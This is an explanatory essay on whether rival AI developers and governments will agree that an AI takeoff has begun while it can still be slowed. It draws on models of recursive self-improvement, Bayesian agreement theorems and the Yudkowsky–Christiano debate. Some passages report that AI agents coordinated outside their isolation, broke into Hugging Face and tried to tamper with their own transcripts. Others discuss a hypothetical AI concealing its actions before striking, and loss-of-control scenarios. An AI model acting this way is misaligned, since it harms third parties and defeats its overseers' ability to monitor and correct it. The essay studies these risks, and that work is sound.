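# Will people agree that an AI takeoff has begun while there is still time to slow it?

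## What it means for agreement to come too late

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI moves from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Researchers, company heads and officials disagree about whether one is coming, how long it would last and how anyone would recognise its start. Some of them want the option of slowing AI development if one starts. Slowing it would require the consent of people who now disagree, so it matters when they agree as well as whether they do.

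Suppose Mara and Joel run rival AI companies and follow the same benchmarks and model releases. Mara thinks AI has begun to speed up its own development, while Joel thinks progress is fast for the usual reasons, more chips and more researchers. Neither company will slow down unless the other does. If Mara is right, more evidence will probably convince Joel eventually, but by then it may be too late to slow down.

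### What they disagree about

Mara's claim is about self-acceleration, meaning growth in the pace of AI progress that is due to AI's own contribution to AI research. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff driven by self-acceleration, in which years of progress happen within months or less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also uses the measure of years of progress within months.

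Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at all such activities could design better machines than humans can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. His abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he was not arguing for delay. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good's argument depends on an unstated repetition, with each machine building the next. Ord's definition of recursive self-improvement includes cases where AI raises the speed of progress by some multiple and stops there, or where the gains quickly fizzle out. So Mara could be right about self-acceleration and still never see a takeoff.

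People can reasonably disagree about whether a takeoff has begun. GovAI, a research organisation for AI governance, summarises the 2026 paper and reports Anthropic's figure that AI systems did 26% of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. That figure shows that research is being automated, but not whether the automation makes progress self-sustaining. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) ran a model of AI research many times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, and a self-sustaining acceleration with fixed computing power and human labour occurred in 49% of the runs. One input, the rate at which AI gets more efficient in its use of computing power, accounted for 45% of the uncertainty, so two people who guess differently about that rate could reach opposite conclusions.

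Watching the speed of progress will not settle it either. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the loop with a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use:

R = χa / σ

In this formula, *a* is how much a gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later AI research, χ is the fraction of that boost that survives testing, review and training to reach the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Gains compound from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. The formula does not include the overall scale of research effort, so a company that doubles its spending may progress very fast even with R below 1, as Joel supposes.

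In the reverse case, the loop is self-amplifying but practically invisible, which is a problem for anybody hoping for an early warning. In an invented example, R is 1.1, an improvement takes half a year to produce a better system, and growing difficulty alone would cut research productivity by about 40% a year. Under Burtsev's approximation, a small extra gain then grows at about 4% a year and takes nearly eighteen years to double. Growth at that rate is not an emergency, but if R keeps climbing, the loop may become visible only once it is already fast.

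Burtsev adds that rival companies borrow each other's ideas, tools and staff, so the network as a whole can be self-amplifying even while every company's own number stays below 1. Joel could correctly find no self-amplification at his own company and still be wrong to conclude that the industry has none.

### How evidence moves a belief

A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Updating is easiest with odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, because the new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so updating them means adding the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

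Suppose Joel thinks there is a 10% chance that self-acceleration has begun, or odds of 1 to 9. He then reads a report that he considers four times as likely to appear if self-acceleration has begun as if it has not. His odds rise to 4 to 9, or about 31%. In log-odds, he started at −2.20 and the report added 1.39, bringing him to −0.81. If Mara starts at 50% and interprets the report the same way, she rises to 80%. Both have moved by 1.39 in log-odds, so they are as far apart on that scale as before.

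People may well interpret the same evidence differently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists a roughly fourfold productivity gain, which Anthropic's researchers reported for themselves with Claude Mythos Preview, among the best evidence for acceleration, but warns that the figure is probably too high. Someone who thinks researchers would report a large gain whether or not AI progress was accelerating will give the report a likelihood ratio near 1 and barely change their view.

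The same evidence can even drive two reasonable people apart. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart prove that each moves away from the other exactly when the evidence counts against the hypothesis for the person who started with the lower probability (a likelihood ratio below 1) and in favor of it for the person who started with the higher one (a ratio above 1). In their example, two polling experts give a party chances of 5/12 and 7/12 of winning an election. After learning who won the primaries, they move to 1/3 and 2/3, because the first thinks the party has picked its weaker candidate and the second thinks it has picked its stronger one. Evidence about AI could divide people in the same way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding by AI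 grew a hundredfold in six months as a sign that AI has become far more valuable in research. Joel might take it as a sign that each unit of such work adds very little.

On the optimistic side, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two people who start with different priors but keep observing the same data forever will come to make nearly identical forecasts about everything still to come. The condition is that neither gives zero probability to anything the other thinks possible. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarises the result as "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data". The conclusion holds "almost surely", meaning that each person gives it probability 1. But the theorem guarantees agreement only in the limit, with no bound on how long it takes. QuantEcon's *Merging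 of Opinions*, an online lecture, simulates a sceptic who expects a coin to land heads 11% of the time and an optimist who expects 89%. On a scale where 1 is total disagreement about the future and 0 is none, they begin at 0.99. The average distance is still 0.489 after 500 tosses and 0.299 after 2,000.

The theorem's conditions are demanding for Mara and Joel. Nielsen and Stewart object that the condition about zero probabilities assumes a great deal of initial agreement. If Joel is certain that AI cannot accelerate itself, no amount of data will change his mind. They must also see the same data, but much of the evidence about self-acceleration is held inside companies. This is presumably one reason *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* asks policymakers to get more visibility into the automation of AI research. AI progress also does not supply thousands of clean,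 repeated tosses. The theorem gives some reason to expect open-minded people to agree eventually, but almost none to expect them to agree by any particular date.

### What would count as agreeing

The theorem is about people assigning similar probabilities, which is what people usually mean by agreement. But similar probabilities are a poor guide to whether Mara and Joel will slow down together.

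Whether each person supports slowing AI development also depends on their action threshold, the probability of a takeoff above which they would back slowing. A simple way to set this threshold is to compare the harm from two mistakes, slowing when no takeoff has begun (C) and failing to slow a real one (L). Slowing is the better bet once the probability of a takeoff exceeds C / (C + L). The threshold is 20% for someone who thinks the second mistake is four times as bad as the first, and 50% for someone who thinks they are equally bad.

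Suppose for simplicity that Mara and Joel treat self-acceleration as the start of a takeoff, so their probabilities of 80% and 31% apply to a takeoff too. If her threshold for slowing is 50% and his is 20%, both now favour slowing, although their probabilities are 49 percentage points apart. If both had put the probability at 40%, they would have disagreed about whether to slow. Similar probabilities are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for joint action. At least where nobody can compel anybody, joint action requires the second kind of agreement, in which both people are above their own thresholds.

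Among rivals, it may not be enough for each to be above their own threshold. Joel, at 31%, would slow down if Mara did, but slowing alone would give her the lead, and he doesn't know that she is above her threshold. She doesn't know that he is above his, so both wait. A slowdown between rivals needs a third kind of agreement, in which each also knows that the other is above the threshold. (Strictly, each may also want to know that the other knows this, and so on.) Where an authority can impose a slowdown on everyone, the requirement is lighter. Enough of the people who decide must be above their thresholds, and a vote both shows that they are and settles the matter.

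Mara and Joel can each know exactly where the other stands and still disagree. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if people share a prior but have seen different private information, and their probabilities are common knowledge between them, then those probabilities must be equal, as QuantEcon explains. Mara and Joel start from different priors, so the result doesn't apply to them. Their disagreement does no harm to a joint slowdown as long as both are above their thresholds.

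### Three durations

"Too late" can now have a definite meaning. Start the clock when self-acceleration starts. The time to agree runs from there until the people whose consent a slowdown needs have reached whichever kind of agreement it requires. The response time runs from their decision to slow AI development until the slowdown takes effect. The intervention window runs from the start of self-acceleration until slowing it is no longer feasible. Assuming the decision follows at once, agreement comes too late if

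time to agree + response time > intervention window.

In an invented example, people have twelve months to slow a takeoff, but they take eight to agree that it has begun and six more to respond, so they are two months late. They would have had a month to spare if they had agreed within five months or responded in three. Agreeing in advance on what to do would shorten the time needed to agree, and perhaps the time needed to respond. This comparison matters only if Mara is right. If nothing is accelerating, the error to fear is a damaging slowdown for no reason.

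Part of the time it takes people to agree is spent on measurement. On simulated data, the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) detected a doubling in the pace of progress about three months after it happened, with a fairly high rate of false alarms. Those three months would pass before Mara and Joel began to argue about the cause.

The response time depends on institutions, and there is little reason to think they would speed up along with the technology. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine a century of technological change arriving in a decade. They compare making decisions in that decade to living through the original century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They think advice from AI could help, but that human brains and institutional schedules would still slow decisions.

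The window is the least familiar of the three, though the idea has reached the news. Olson (2026) reported on the warning for Axios in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. If an intelligence explosion fits years of progress into months, its window presumably lasts months too. A faster takeoff would shorten the window, but it might also produce stronger evidence sooner and so shorten the time people take to agree. Speed alone therefore doesn't determine whether agreement comes too late, and much of the dispute is about whether the window or the time to agree shrinks faster.

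Agreement can also come too late for some measures and aims but in time for others. Ord mentions several possible restrictions, including enforced pauses at set capability levels and limits on how much capability may increase per month. A pause tied to a capability level achieves nothing if AI has already passed that level when the pause takes effect. A monthly limit introduced at the same time could still slow whatever growth remains, provided somebody can enforce it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that agreements to share power after advanced AI arrives are feasible only if people work on them before an intelligence explosion, so a slowdown could come in time to help with safety testing but much too late for those agreements.

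## The case that agreement will come too late

Mara's fear will come true only if the evidence of a takeoff stays open to dispute until late, and too little time then remains to slow it. Different writers have argued for each condition.

### Smoke without an alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligent AI, argued for the first half in a 2017 essay claiming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, has no fire alarm. He starts with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students answered a questionnaire while smoke filled the room. Of eight groups of three students, five never reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Students who were alone reported it 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to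 care did so only 10% of the time.

If each student in a group of three had been as likely to respond as a student alone, independently of the others, at least one would have responded in 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone responded in only three groups in eight, or 38%, so being in a group made students far less likely to act. Yudkowsky attributes this to pluralistic ignorance, in which each student tries to look calm while glancing at the others, and so sees only people who look calm.

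Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm gets people to leave a building even though it is poor evidence of fire. Most alarms go off when nothing is burning, so smoke under a door should worry people more. People leave when the alarm sounds because it creates common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody will look foolish for walking out. Rivals need the same kind of common knowledge for a joint slowdown. Yudkowsky suggests that readers who feel too uncertain to act on AI imagine that everyone on Earth shared their probability and thought it right to act on it. If acting then feels easy, their doubts were about how other people would react, not about AI.

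The experiment is weak evidence for conclusions about companies and governments. It put strangers together for minutes, while the argument about AI has run for years among people who know each other's work. Pluralistic ignorance also requires people who are privately alarmed but publicly calm. Joel is calm in private too, because he thinks nothing unusual is happening, so an alarm that revealed everyone's private views would only show that he disagrees. People may also respond to alarms partly because schools drilled them to, which doesn't depend on common knowledge in the same way.

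Yudkowsky's defenders could answer that rivalry makes it harder to act on a warning than it was in the smoky room. A company that slows down alone risks losing its lead, while a student who raised a false alarm risked brief embarrassment. Companies may also judge each other by what they do. If Mara says she is worried but keeps building, Joel has some reason to discount her worry.

### Why the signs stay open to dispute

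Some future event might still serve as the alarm, but Yudkowsky doubts it, partly because experts have badly misjudged technologies that were about to arrive. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one in Chicago.

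Versions of the Wright story differ. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has Wilbur saying that flight was a thousand years away. It adds that in 1903, two months before the Wrights flew, the New York Times "confidently asserted" that flight would take a million years. The passage it reproduces reads more like mockery than a forecast. The newspaper based its figure of one million to ten million years on how long a bird might take to evolve wings.

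Fermi's 90% confidence left a 10% chance that he was wrong, which makes his estimate less embarrassing than it looks. By the simple rule for action thresholds, a 10% chance was enough to justify acting for anyone who thought that ignoring a real possibility would be more than nine times as bad as chasing a false one. That same year, another physicist, Leo Szilard, wrote to warn the United States about nuclear weapons, although he could not have said when one would be ready.

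Yudkowsky also chose cases in which experts were too pessimistic. Experts can be too optimistic as well, and he mentions the bad feeling left by "AI winters", the slumps that followed earlier hype. His examples therefore can't show how often experts miss a technology that is close. They do support the smaller point that experts say "decades away" when a technology is decades away and sometimes also when it is two years away. If they would say it in either case, the statement has a likelihood ratio near 1, so Joel should take little comfort from it.

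He also argues that a typical researcher is a poor judge of how close the leaders are, because progress depends on the people who know most. Three months before his reactor ran, Fermi could see how to make it work, while people outside the project probably still thought it was far off. AI engineers can't judge by how difficult their work feels either, because companies pay them to do whatever is still difficult. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of eminent researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far away, to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two answered tentatively. One named unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named scoring 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to. Scores jumped within months, but not to 80%, so that prediction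 still stood when he wrote.

Even an AI's success may show less progress than it seems to. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned a little about progress in AI and rather more about chess being easier than they had thought. Yudkowsky expects this to be common, because the impressive tasks that AI masters first will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. He concludes that no sign will convince everyone before an AGI is running.

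Yudkowsky predicted that sceptics near the end would still be pointing out that no AI wrote computer science papers or held a sensible conversation. Chatbots can now hold a sensible conversation, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Sceptics now give other reasons for doubt, as Yudkowsky expected, but they would also have done so if they had been right all along that these feats prove little.

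The current evidence is open to dispute. Anthropic reports that AI writes more than 80% of its code, which the 2026 paper counts as a sign that AI is automating research. Der Spiegel (2026) notes that developers have to check that code line by line, and one interviewee says this is not yet genuine recursive self-improvement.

Interpretations of an attack in July 2026 varied even more widely. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete security tests in isolation from one another coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that the singularity had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). A rebuttal from the University of Sydney cites Vernor Vinge's 1993 definition of the term, in which machines surpass human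 intelligence and improve themselves too fast for people to predict or control. Two professors at the university, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, saw no emerging superintelligence in the attack and blamed "a gross failure of security governance". The 2026 paper gives the attack as an example of how people might lose control of AI.

Altman had sounded an alarm before. Fortune (2025) reports that he wrote "the takeoff has started" in June 2025 and that some people accused him of shameless hype. An alarm works only if people trust the person who raises it, and Altman sells AI, which gives people a reason to doubt him. Still, those who ignored him in 2025 may have been right.

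None of this means that people can't learn without an alarm. Yudkowsky grants that there will be smoke, and smoke adds up. Suppose Joel starts at 10% and reads a series of independent reports, each only 1.5 times as likely to appear if self-acceleration has begun as if it has not. Six of them take him to 56%, although he could have explained away any one. (Real reports come from the same few companies, so they are less independent than this and would move him less.)

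Opinion has already moved without a sign that everyone accepted. *If Anyone Builds It* cites forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus, where the expected date of the first general AI went from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 a year later and 2033 the year after that. The page presents this as proof that forecasters keep being surprised, but it also shows that they moved their estimate by sixteen years in just two years. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 probably contributed, though it came too late in the year to explain all of the first drop. In Watson's *«L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années»*, an interview in French, the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that superintelligence is easier to take seriously when AI improves visibly every year. He thinks a sudden breakthrough would have left less time to prepare and made it much harder to draw attention to the danger.

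Yudkowsky could reply that forecasters on a website have little to lose by changing their minds, unlike a company that has to give up revenue. They also only revised a date, which is much less than agreeing that a takeoff has begun. He doubts that even a clear sign would help much, because institutions that mishandle a threat thirty years away will probably mishandle it when it is five years away.

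But he argues only that no alarm will come before AGI is running, which is roughly when a takeoff begins. If the takeoff lasts for years, Joel could wait for AGI and still be in time. So the case that agreement will come too late also needs a reason to expect little time to slow a takeoff once it begins.

### Why the window may be short

In the version of their paper on the website of the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse say that by the time anyone is certain about an intelligence explosion, it will be too late to prepare for one. They call this the evidence dilemma, and compare waiting for certainty to trying to buy home insurance after seeing smoke under the kitchen door. They think an explosion is more likely than not this century and may begin within a decade. Much of the preparation would waste little if it turned out to be unnecessary, so they see no good reason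 to wait.

When smoke appears under the kitchen door, it is too late to buy insurance, but there is still time to leave the house. Some preparations are like insurance, because they take few resources and are useless if made late. Slowing AI is more like evacuating, which is disruptive if there is no fire but still worth doing after smoke appears. Slowing early could delay medical advances, for example. The evidence dilemma is therefore a strong argument for drawing up plans before people agree, but a much weaker one for slowing down that early.

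A short window would also lead to worse decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the Cuban missile crisis at ten times the speed, so that it lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier. Kennedy's advisers agreed that the missiles were there, but in a takeoff people might have to spend part of the time they had arguing about whether there was a crisis.

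The 2026 paper makes a fuller case. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and senior people at companies trying to automate AI research, among them OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They argue that progress in an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments must prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence arrives. Some defences take time however capable AI becomes. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time.

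An explosion could also make evidence harder to get when people need it most. Companies use their newest systems internally first, so one of them could automate much of its research before outsiders noticed. As people do less of the research, they may lose the opportunity and the expertise to spot problems. AI systems might also interfere with the evidence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to tamper with their own transcripts, the kind of record that investigators rely on. The paper adds that a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. A state that expects to do so presumably has less reason to agree to a slowdown.

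The authors set three priorities for policymakers, which bear on different parts of the comparison between agreement, response and window:

- Governments should get more visibility into the automation of AI research. Companies would report standard measures of automation and progress to governments and outside auditors, and independent evaluators might work inside some of them. Present reporting rules either cover internal research poorly or don't specify what to measure. Better data would mainly shorten the time people take to agree.
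- They should develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion. These include limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, tools for checking that rivals comply and options for pausing particular research workloads in data centres. Having them ready would shorten the response time.
- They should prepare society to adapt, with emergency plans, defences against misuse and legal limits on governments' own use of AI. Such safeguards can take years to set up, so starting after the capabilities arrive would be too late however quickly people agreed.

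The paper describes dangers in its own proposals. A government with the power to slow AI research could use that power against every company except a favoured one.

The authors don't say how soon after the start of an explosion the window for action might close. They presumably expect it to stay open for a while, since there would otherwise be little point in preparing to pause workloads. In their illustrative calculation, the pace of progress rises tenfold over about a year and a half. They also say that productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the level that would trigger an explosion, and that AI could speed up safety research and help institutions respond. In a note at the end, they concede that defining an intelligence explosion precisely is "tricky" and leave it to future work. That is awkward for a plan that relies on detecting the start of one, because Mara and Joel could have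 all the data they wanted and still disagree about what would count as the start.

People from rival companies put their names to the same warning before any explosion had begun, which is some evidence against the pessimists. But they agreed only that an explosion is possible and that governments should prepare, which didn't require any of their employers to slow down.

### Whether anyone would notice

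Bostrom has suggested that people might pass the decisive point without knowing it. In remarks to Business Insider, relayed by The Week, he compares the singularity to a black hole. Someone who falls across the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can return, is cut off from the rest of the universe but notices no change. Mara and Joel might likewise still be arguing, in offices that looked much as they had the year before, after a slowdown had become impossible. One reason they might see so little is that, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), even a rapid explosion inside the labs could take far longer to transform daily life.

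One weakness of the comparison is that physics fixes where an event horizon lies, while people's ability to slow AI depends on who controls the chips and data centres and on whether rivals will cooperate. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, says in The Week that people can still "perfectly well shut this stuff off" and that they don't mainly because of greed. This is a good reply to the belief that we have already passed the horizon, which Axios describes as increasingly common among the people building frontier AI. It doesn't settle whether people would notice if they were losing the ability to shut AI off. And if greed prevents a shutdown now, it could keep doing so until a shutdown is impossible. Bostrom himself sees only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement and says that current AI still can't learn continually on the job.

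If Anyone Builds It goes further, arguing that there is "a strong chance" nobody will know when smarter-than-human AI is coming until it is too late for the international community to do anything. It concludes that people must be able to act while uncertain. However, its evidence is mostly bad predictions about dates, and people who fail to predict a breakthrough may still recognise one that is under way. Wilbur Wright was wrong by decades about when he would fly, but he knew when he had done it. By Yudkowsky's account, the news spread so slowly that respected thinkers were still calling such flight impossible four years later. If a takeoff begins inside an AI company, the company's researchers may likewise know well before the governments and rivals that would have to agree to a slowdown.

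## The case that the evidence will arrive in time

Joel can expect AI to transform the world and still expect everyone to notice in time. People who share his confidence have different reasons for it. Some think weaker AI will cause years of obvious upheaval before anything dangerous exists. Others think the feedback loop of AI improving AI is too weak to cause a takeoff soon, or that the world adopts new technology slowly, however good it is. These reasons can conflict. If the world adopts AI slowly, for instance, the upheaval that the first group expects as a warning may never come.

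### Weaker AI comes first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for early warning in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds". He predicted that world output, which now takes about 25 years to double, will double over a complete four-year period before the first single year in which it doubles. Likewise, he expected it to double over eight years before it doubles over two. Doubling in four years takes average growth of 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. If he is right, the world economy will spend years growing faster than anyone has ever seen before growth becomes explosive.

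Christiano argued that before people build an incredibly capable AI, they will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would still be immensely useful, so people would put it to work, and it would change economic growth and military power almost as much as the better one. The name "slow takeoff" is slightly misleading, because on this view AI has large effects well before superintelligence arrives. Christiano expected that by the time it arrived, strange things would already be happening and most people would probably be alarmed. But he didn't think this made the world safe, because the whole process might take only a few years and people could easily fail if they hadn't prepared.

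Scott Alexander points out in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that the Industrial Revolution is part of a smooth curve on a long graph of British output, and that chess programs also improved gradually. If AI takeoff is similarly gradual, he explains, people could test AI slightly below human level and bring governments on board. In a fast takeoff, most people would still think transformative AI was thirty years away.

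The amount of warning depends on the path growth takes. If output grows by 8%, 14%, 22% and 35% in four successive years, it doubles. The 8% would already be extraordinary, and it would come about three years before an explosive year could begin. But output also doubles in four years if it grows by 3% in each of the first three and 83% in the last. That path passes the test too, with almost no warning. Christiano's argument for smooth progress makes it unlikely, so the warning depends more on progress being smooth than on the test being passed.

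In the exchange published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky doubts that takeoff will be smooth. He expects economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone, with no explosive boom in between. He accepts that powerful systems have weaker forerunners, but not that the forerunners have proportionate effects. He notes that the first nuclear reactor was almost critical an hour before it went critical, but wasn't much use as a source of power at that point. Similarly, the Wright brothers built prototypes, but not ones that flew 80% slower. He also argues that an AI able to conceal 95% of what it was doing would wait to strike until it could conceal everything.

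He adds that regulation could keep the effects of useful AI from showing up in economic statistics. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if bureaucracy takes up most of the time before anyone receives it. Alexander shows how even smooth progress could look abrupt by imagining an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports an improvement on some benchmark, but society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

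Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about chimpanzees, whose brains are much like ours but who have none of our technology. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that a small change in design can produce many new abilities at once. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for designing technology, so it could leave simple improvements unused. AI companies do select for usefulness, so he thinks they would already have exploited such improvements. Alexander compares evolution to a company that forgot to set up a sales department, then opened one and saw its sales soar overnight. Yudkowsky grants that the difference matters somewhat, but says researchers could still find a design that generalises widely before weaker systems have spread through the economy.

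Each has been partly right since then. Smith notes in *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* that AI recently disproved an 87-year-old mathematical conjecture, while productivity growth has been decent but "nothing really amazing". Joel would have had plenty of warning from watching what AI can do, but very little from economic output.

When Alexander wrote, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause. If AI took over that soon, no four-year doubling would have come first. But Christiano called for a pause without waiting for one, so other evidence was enough for him.

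### A loop too weak to run away

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, thinks there is more time because AI doesn't improve itself strongly enough. In September 2026 he calculated that the feedback loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects AI to do research autonomously one day, but he doesn't think that would be enough, because each gain in capability would still speed up research by less than the one before.

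In Burtsev's terms, this corresponds roughly to a reproduction number, R, of between 0.1 and 0.2. Each gain leads to another that is a tenth to a fifth as large, which leads to a smaller one still. The total effect is the original gain multiplied by 1 + R + R² and so on, which equals 1 / (1 − R). A 10% improvement would eventually amount to between 11% and 12.5%, which is useful but far from an explosion.

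Naam prefers evidence from AI's actual work to its test scores. OpenAI reported that its models, working without human help, succeeded 86% of the time on internal research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their success rate was 80% for tasks of about 15 minutes, and July's results were similar to the January-to-July average. Extrapolating from benchmarks would put the task length for 80% success at about four hours for one of OpenAI's recent models. In Anthropic's figures, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none fully autonomously. To run the research loop alone, AI would have to complete many tasks in sequence, some of which take people weeks or months.

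Later data were similar. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% task length at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

Using more copies of the same AI may not help much either. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that many agents can get through many problems faster, but their advantage on harder problems shrinks quickly and may disappear. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the blog Interconnects, argues that adding agents and computing power also adds waste and repetition.

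The need for real-world data could also slow a takeoff. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, says that much of the knowledge AI research requires is in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has run. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, he thinks the first attempt to train AI on the recordings would fail. He expects problems like these to lengthen a takeoff by several years. Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks AI could learn faster than that. Humans need far less data than current AI, so he thinks better learning algorithms must be possible, and that AI could develop them mostly in digital environments.

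Naam says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next to do so. He thinks a conceptual breakthrough could change his conclusions. He also says that benchmarks and OpenAI's tasks aren't directly comparable.

His measures may also fail to capture the strength of the loop for other reasons. They count how often AI succeeds alone, but an AI that needs frequent correction can still make a researcher several times faster. Researchers may also give AI harder tasks at any given length as it improves, so its success rate could stay flat while its contribution grows.

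METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, tried to measure the acceleration itself. Dean Ball (2026), in *Iron Makes Iron*, quotes its finding that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

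Naam gives METR's figure as 1.9 times the old pace. If AI caused 80% of the increase, it accounts for 0.72 of the 1.9, or about 38% of current progress. In the simple loop above, R equals the share of progress that comes from feedback, so R would be about 0.38. The loop might then still be too weak to sustain itself, but it would need to be only about 2.6 times stronger, rather than the five to ten times Naam estimates. This calculation is only a rough way to compare the two claims, because it assumes that AI contributed nothing before the acceleration and that the loop has had time to settle.

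METR's finding is open to challenge too. Ball reports that sceptics complained about Anthropic's heavy redactions and pointed out that its spending on computing power had grown even faster. METR says faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of it to spending and other inputs. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, thinks the sceptics underrate what is coming. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI improved very quickly once it could practise on problems with checkable answers.

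If Naam is right, people should first see AI complete longer and longer research tasks inside companies, while humans still have to step in. Going from 15-minute tasks to tasks that fill a 40-hour working week would take a little over seven doublings, or almost two and a half years at an assumed four months per doubling. It would take longer if progress on real tasks stayed as slow as Naam says it has been, and less time after the kind of breakthrough he allows for. Once the loop could sustain itself, how fast it escalated would also depend on how long each round takes, which Ord calls the generation time.

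### Slow effects in the world

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would expect slow change even if the loop were strong. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually and under human control. They distinguish between inventing methods, turning them into products and getting people to adopt those products. Adoption can take decades even when invention is fast. Electric power did little for productivity for almost forty years, partly because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work to benefit from it. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

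On this view, people would first see unreliable products, accidents and misuse, mostly on a scale they could learn from. Even if people let it, AI would take decades to gain enough influence to endanger society as a whole. Mara and Joel would have time to disagree, watch what happened and change their policies.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to early restraint. Resilience here means society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, for instance through better cyber defences, incident reporting and more technical expertise in government. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few developers, partly because that would concentrate power and create single points of failure. Drastic measures against superintelligence could make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, while resilience would help either way. Joel might therefore support resilience at a much lower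 probability of a takeoff than he would require for a slowdown, because he would lose less if he were wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified that "normal" doesn't mean unimportant or predictable. In late 2025, they issued a joint statement with the team behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI research accelerates very quickly. Both groups agreed that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. That is a considerable concession to Mara, although Narayanan and Kapoor still think such an explosion is unlikely.

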